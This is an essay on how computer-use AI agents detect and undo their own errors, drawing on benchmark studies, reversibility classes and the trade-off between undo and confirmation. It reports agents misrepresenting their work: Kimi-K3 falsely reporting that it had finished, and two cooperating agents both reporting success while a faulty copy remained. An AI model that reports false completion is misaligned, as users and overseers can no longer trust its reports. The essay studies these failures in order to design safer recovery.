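An agent that deletes a signed contract does less harm if the contract is still in the bin. To recover it, someone has to notice the error and work out how to undo it. The earlier state must still exist, and restoring it must not cause new damage.

The chance of a full recovery is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

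P(recovery) = P(notice) × P(find) × P(available) × P(restore cleanly)

If recovery took four steps and each succeeded 90% of the time, an agent would fully recover from about 66% of its errors. An agent that notices only 40% of its errors can't recover from more than 40% of them, however good the undo command is, unless a person notices some of the others.

### How people notice their errors

Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* examines how people discover their own errors. In a diary study, she collected nearly 600 everyday errors, from slips of movement to memory lapses and errors of judgement. She sorted the ways people noticed them into three broad groups: action-based detection, outcome-based detection and detection through limiting functions.

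A typist who feels a finger strike the wrong key has noticed the error through action-based detection. If they notice only when they see the misspelt word, they have detected the error by its outcome. If they enter 31 June in a form and the form won't accept it, a limiting function has stopped them.

An agent that gets only an "OK" after each click can't sense a misclick the way a person can feel a finger land on the wrong key. To notice the error, it depends on the next screenshot and on limits such as a form that rejects impossible dates.

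People generally catch slips more readily than mistakes because the result of a slip differs from what they intended. Someone who meant to delete a draft but deleted the final version may soon see that the draft is still there. If they deleted the final version because they believed it was obsolete, the folder looks as they expected, and they may not discover the mistake until a colleague asks for the file.

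### How often agents notice

Bu and colleagues measured noticing errors separately from recovering from them in the 1,216 test cases of GUI-RobustEval. When an agent takes over a run that contains an error, a language model reads the agent's first thought and judges whether the agent has recognised that something is wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised a problem in 65.4% of cases, GPT 5.1 in 33.9% and GUI-Owl-7B in 5.9%. Qwen3-VL-Plus was also the judge, but people agreed with at least 96% of its verdicts in a sample.

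An agent that detects an error may still be unable to repair it. GPT 5.1 detected about a third of the errors whether it worked alone or with Jedi-7B, a separate grounding model. When each setup took over one step after the error, GPT 5.1 alone completed 16.5% of the tasks and the pair completed 44.2%. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to the separation of planning from grounding, which made the pair's repairs more effective.

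Recovery also varied with the type of error:

| Error | Nearest human type | Average success after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Slip | 45.4% |
| Grounding failure | Slip | 35.2% |
| Missed necessary step | Lapse or mistake | 28.6% |
| Lack of knowledge | Mistake | 22.9% |
| Misunderstood objective | Mistake | 16.7% |

The order matches the human pattern, although these figures measure completed tasks rather than detected errors. Some categories are also small, with 21 typing errors and 23 misunderstood objectives. Wrong targets, which include description slips, don't fit the pattern, since agents seldom recovered from them. Recovery may depend more on whether the error leaves a visible trace than on whether it was a slip or a mistake.

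### Errors that stay hidden

Desktop tasks in GUI-RobustEval are fairly short. In CUA-Recovery, whose tasks span several applications, Hu and colleagues tested whether agents can still repair an error many steps later. Six agents resumed their own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the error, without being told that anything was wrong. The test set has 2,250 of these starting points.

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any of these distances, a rate Claude Opus 4.8 reached five steps after the error. GPT 5.5 had the best completion rate, finishing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when it resumed 20 steps after the error. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

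The errors took a median of 17 steps to become evident. Of the failures that became evident during the run, 60% did so only at the last step. One user asked the agent Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

As an error spreads, its effects become easier to see, but the agent may no longer have a record of its cause. The agents in this test kept only their 20 most recent screenshots. When GPT 5.5 resumed 25 steps after an error instead of 20, it noticed more errors (21.0% against 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9% against 25.5%). The 20-step and 25-step groups contained different failures, so the lost screenshot may explain only part of the drop in completed tasks.

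Even agents that noticed an error seldom repaired it. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent noticed the problem succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other runs. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of the problem's consequences.

General ability doesn't reliably predict how well an agent notices its own errors either. In another benchmark, Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the tasks when it started from scratch, but noticed at most 18.5% of its own errors. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. This may be because a capable agent avoids the obvious errors, so the ones left in its failed runs are harder to spot.

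### Training agents to notice

Developers can train agents to notice more of their own errors, but the results depend on whose errors they use for training. Bu and colleagues trained two versions of a model on 100,000 examples each, a tenth of which showed reflection on an error. The version whose examples of reflection came from people's errors noticed 17.2% of the errors in GUI-RobustEval and recovered from 11.5%, while the version whose examples came from agents' errors noticed 26.6% and recovered from 19.5%. The reflections may also have differed in quality, but the result suggests that human errors poorly represent the errors an agent needs to learn to correct.

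Hu and colleagues found that training on repaired runs raised their base model's awareness from 19.9% to 35.2%, while training on runs that had gone well from the start raised it only to 23.6%.

An agent can also learn to reflect too much. Bu and colleagues got the best results when reflective examples made up 10% of the training data. When they raised the share to 30%, success on OSWorld fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, lower than with no reflective examples.

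### What a diagnosis adds

An agent that has failed may do better if someone tells it what went wrong. In CUADebug, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, they returned the computer to one step before the error and let the agent try again. In another, they let it continue from step 51, after its original 50 steps.

| What the agent received | Success after going back | Success without going back |
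|---|---|---|
| The history of the run | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Its own diagnosis | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| A human diagnosis | 31.9% | 29.2% |

After going back, the agent completed 20 tasks with only the history, 22 with its own diagnosis and 46 with a human's. Its own diagnosis may have helped so little because the model that made the error misread the evidence again when it looked for the cause.

Humans chose the restart point in all three of these conditions, so even the 13.9% includes help that an agent wouldn't have in real use. The researchers also knew that every run had failed. The prompt format varied with the kind of help, which may account for some of the gains.

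Returning to the earlier state raised the success rate only slightly, but it may have saved work. With a human diagnosis, the agent took an average of 22 turns if it went back and 46 if it didn't. Many OSWorld tasks involve documents and settings that an agent can correct by editing them again, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of undo for a deleted file.

A separate check of the screen could help catch errors. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype in which the user lists what should change and what must stay the same. For example, an agent that postpones a briefing by a day should change the calendar entry and the team announcement, but leave the flight booking alone. A second model checks new screenshots against both lists without seeing the agent's reasoning.

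The list of things that must stay the same makes damage detectable even if the agent never looks at the damage. But the list covers only things that someone thought to include and that the screen shows.

### Undo messages that disappear

Once an agent has noticed an error, it has to find a way to undo it. After a deletion or a move, many programs show a toast, a short message that disappears on its own and often includes an Undo link. In Gao's component tests, agents succeeded in 10 of 27 attempts at the toast tasks, compared with 19 of 27 for dialogs. The toast score doesn't measure how well agents use Undo links specifically.

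An Undo link also has to stay on the screen long enough. If an agent needs about 6.5 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting click, as in Xu's measurements, and notices its error k steps late, it will click Undo after roughly

t = 6.5 × (k + 1) seconds

If the program takes a screenshot as soon as the undo toast appears, an agent that notices the mistake at once needs 6.5 seconds to respond, so it would miss a toast that lasts 5 seconds. An agent that notices one step later needs 13 seconds, and one that notices 17 steps later, the median delay in CUA-Recovery, needs almost two minutes. A person who sees the wrong email vanish from the inbox can often reach the undo link in time.

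Longer-lasting toasts would help, but it would be better to keep the undo option in a permanent place. One of Gao's design rules is that outcomes should remain available to the reader instead of appearing only briefly. A mail program could list recent deletions on a page with an Undo button beside each one. If the developer can't change the mail program, the program that runs the agent could record each toast and pass its text to the model, so that the agent at least has a record of what happened.

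Keyboard undo doesn't expire after a few seconds, but Ctrl+Z acts on whatever has focus, so it may undo something in the wrong document. Most programs also undo actions in reverse order, so an agent can't undo an edit it made 17 edits ago without undoing the later ones too.

There can also be several ways to try to recover the same lost work, and only some of them succeed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Opening the address again produced an empty form in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab restored what had been typed in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Neither method recovered text from an editor with formatting in any of the three browsers.

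These were local test pages, and the researchers controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the results can't be used to rank the browsers. But they show that an agent can't assume that recovering a tab will also recover the draft in it.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose that developers decide before an action how far anyone could reverse it. They define five classes, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each:

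| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
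| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can put that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A contract in the user's own bin would normally pass all three. It would fail the second if only an administrator could restore it. A contract that the agent posted on a public web page fails the third even if the agent takes it down a minute later, because someone may already have read it.

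The classes separate undo, such as moving a file back out of the bin, from compensation, such as cancelling a hotel booking for a known fee, which leaves the user in an acceptable position. Sending a correction after a wrong email also compensates in the ordinary sense, since it limits the harm. But if the first email gave confidential figures to an outsider, Waghmare and Sufi still class sending it as irreversible.

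They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call directly instead of clicking through a screen. Of the 203 that change something, the draft ratings class only 31 (15%) as restorable and 115 (57%) as irreversible. These ratings are judgments about a particular set of tools and may not apply to an agent's actions in an ordinary desktop program with a working undo command.

The judgments are also shaky. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, and of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a higher class and six put it in a lower one. The sample contained all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but he placed only two tools in that class. Most of his ratings were AI proposals that he approved in batches, so the review isn't an independent check, and the 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change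 and who could reverse it.

### Whether the classes reduce interruptions

If agents could take restorable actions without asking, users might face fewer approval requests and get less used to clicking through them. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying several approval rules to recorded runs. The simplest required approval for every action that changed something. Their own rule required approval for any action that was compensable or worse, and for sending data out after the agent had read some.

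Over 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have asked 1,895 times under the simple rule and 1,904 times under the rule based on reversibility, or about 1.6 times per run under each. The added caution about outgoing data raised the number of requests, and the agent could restore few of the recorded changes exactly.

Saving a copy of a file before changing it can make the change reversible. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the researchers' conditions for saving a copy, and all 15 were undone exactly in simulation. But only one of the 15 was in a harmless run, so saving copies spared the user one request in 1,904. It might help much more with an agent that mostly edits private documents.

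### Restoring without new damage

Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase changes other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and in some cases someone else edited it afterwards. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Later edit lost | Later edit lost |
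| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Nothing restored, nothing lost | Nothing restored, nothing lost |
| Three-way merge | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept | Nothing restored, nothing lost |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the test file. A three-way merge can remove only the agent's changes by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. When the agent's edit and a later edit affect the same line, a person has to decide what to keep.

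Restoring the whole file looks successful if the only test is whether the file matches the original. The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but destroyed the row.

Undo can also remove the wrong change. Git, a program that records successive versions of code, lets users step back from the latest version. In one of the tests, another contributor saved a version after the agent had saved its own. The standard undo then removed the contributor's version from the history, because it was now the latest, and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk.

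When an error is noticed late, undoing it is more likely to remove good work too, because more work has been done after the error. Some of that work may be the agent's own. If an agent restores the version of a spreadsheet from 17 steps earlier, it removes the wrong figure along with everything it has done correctly since.

### Recording the way back in advance

Before making each change, a program can record how to reverse it, instead of saving whole files. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for several agents working on the same system at once. For example, before an agent applies new settings to a cluster of servers, its tool stores an instruction to reapply the old ones. If a change happens in the wrong order, the surrounding framework can then reverse it without calling the model.

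This works well when a tool's effect is known in advance. No single action undoes every mouse click, since the same click may select a file on one screen and delete it on another. The program surrounding a computer-use agent therefore has to recognise what the control does, or save the files or the whole virtual desktop before the click. Restoring a virtual desktop brings back everything stored on it, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. Yang and colleagues note that their own recovery points can't undo everything either.

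Reversing a change also doesn't repair what others have built on it. Lyu and colleagues describe two agents working on a server cluster where several services were running a faulty version of their software. One agent listed the affected services and repaired them. Before it had repaired one of them, the other agent read that service's version number and created a trial copy with the same faulty software. Both agents reported success, but the copy remained faulty.

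CoAgent handles such cases by notifying an agent when a value it has read changes. The agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that relied on the old value. In 5% of trials, a low-cost model misjudged whether the change mattered. An office agent would need something similar if it entered a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and then copied it into a report, because correcting the spreadsheet alone would leave the report wrong.

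### Is undo better than confirmation?

The case for Gao's rule, "Reversal over confirmation," is strong for people. A confirmation dialog interrupts every deletion, including the correct ones, and makes people decide before they can see the result. With undo, they only have to act when something has gone wrong, and they can see the result before deciding.

The two can be compared with the symbols used earlier for confirmation dialogs: e for the chance of a wrong deletion, m for the chance that the dialog fails to catch it, L for the loss and C for the cost of confirming. Let n be the chance of a full recovery with undo, and R the cost of that recovery. The average costs per deletion are

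confirmation: C + e × m × L

undo: e × [n × R + (1 − n) × L]

The next table uses a 5% error rate, a loss of one hour, 6.5 seconds for a confirmation and 30 seconds for an undo, all chosen for illustration.

| Errors that the dialog misses | Undo costs less if it recovers more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87% of errors |
| 50% | 47% of errors |
| 90% | 6% of errors |

Undo works much better than a confirmation dialog that someone answers out of habit. If the person reads the dialog carefully, undo has to recover nearly all the errors to be the better choice. The CUA-Recovery results come from long tasks and don't measure undo itself, but they suggest that an agent left to undo its own errors would miss many of them.

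An agent that answers its own confirmation dialogs has a similar weakness, because it tends to confirm a deletion that it wrongly believes is right. With undo, the user can catch the mistake even if the agent doesn't. The agent answers the dialog within seconds, but if the deleted folder stays in the bin for 30 days, the user has that long to notice it's gone.

For agents, undo is more useful if it lasts until a person has had a chance to check the work. The user also needs to know what to check, for example from a list of what the agent deleted, moved or changed. TaskVM shows which steps the user can roll back and warns about effects that it can't automatically compensate for. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the system more with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Both interfaces replayed the same outcomes, so the study measured how people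 felt about recovery, not how many errors they repaired.

Undo can't help when an effect is irreversible. Asking for confirmation first at least gives someone a chance to stop a payment or a message to an outsider. Compensating for the effect afterwards may cost more than anyone expected, as it did for Citigroup, where cancelling the remaining orders couldn't reverse the sale of $1.4 billion of shares.

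Some irreversible actions become reversible if the program delays them. Mail programs that let people "unsend" a message usually hold it for a few seconds before sending it. That is enough for someone who spots a wrong address just after clicking Send, but an agent may need longer than that to take its next step. A program could hold an agent's outgoing mail for an hour, or until the user has looked through it. The delay would be a nuisance for urgent replies, and it would not protect users who never checked the held messages.
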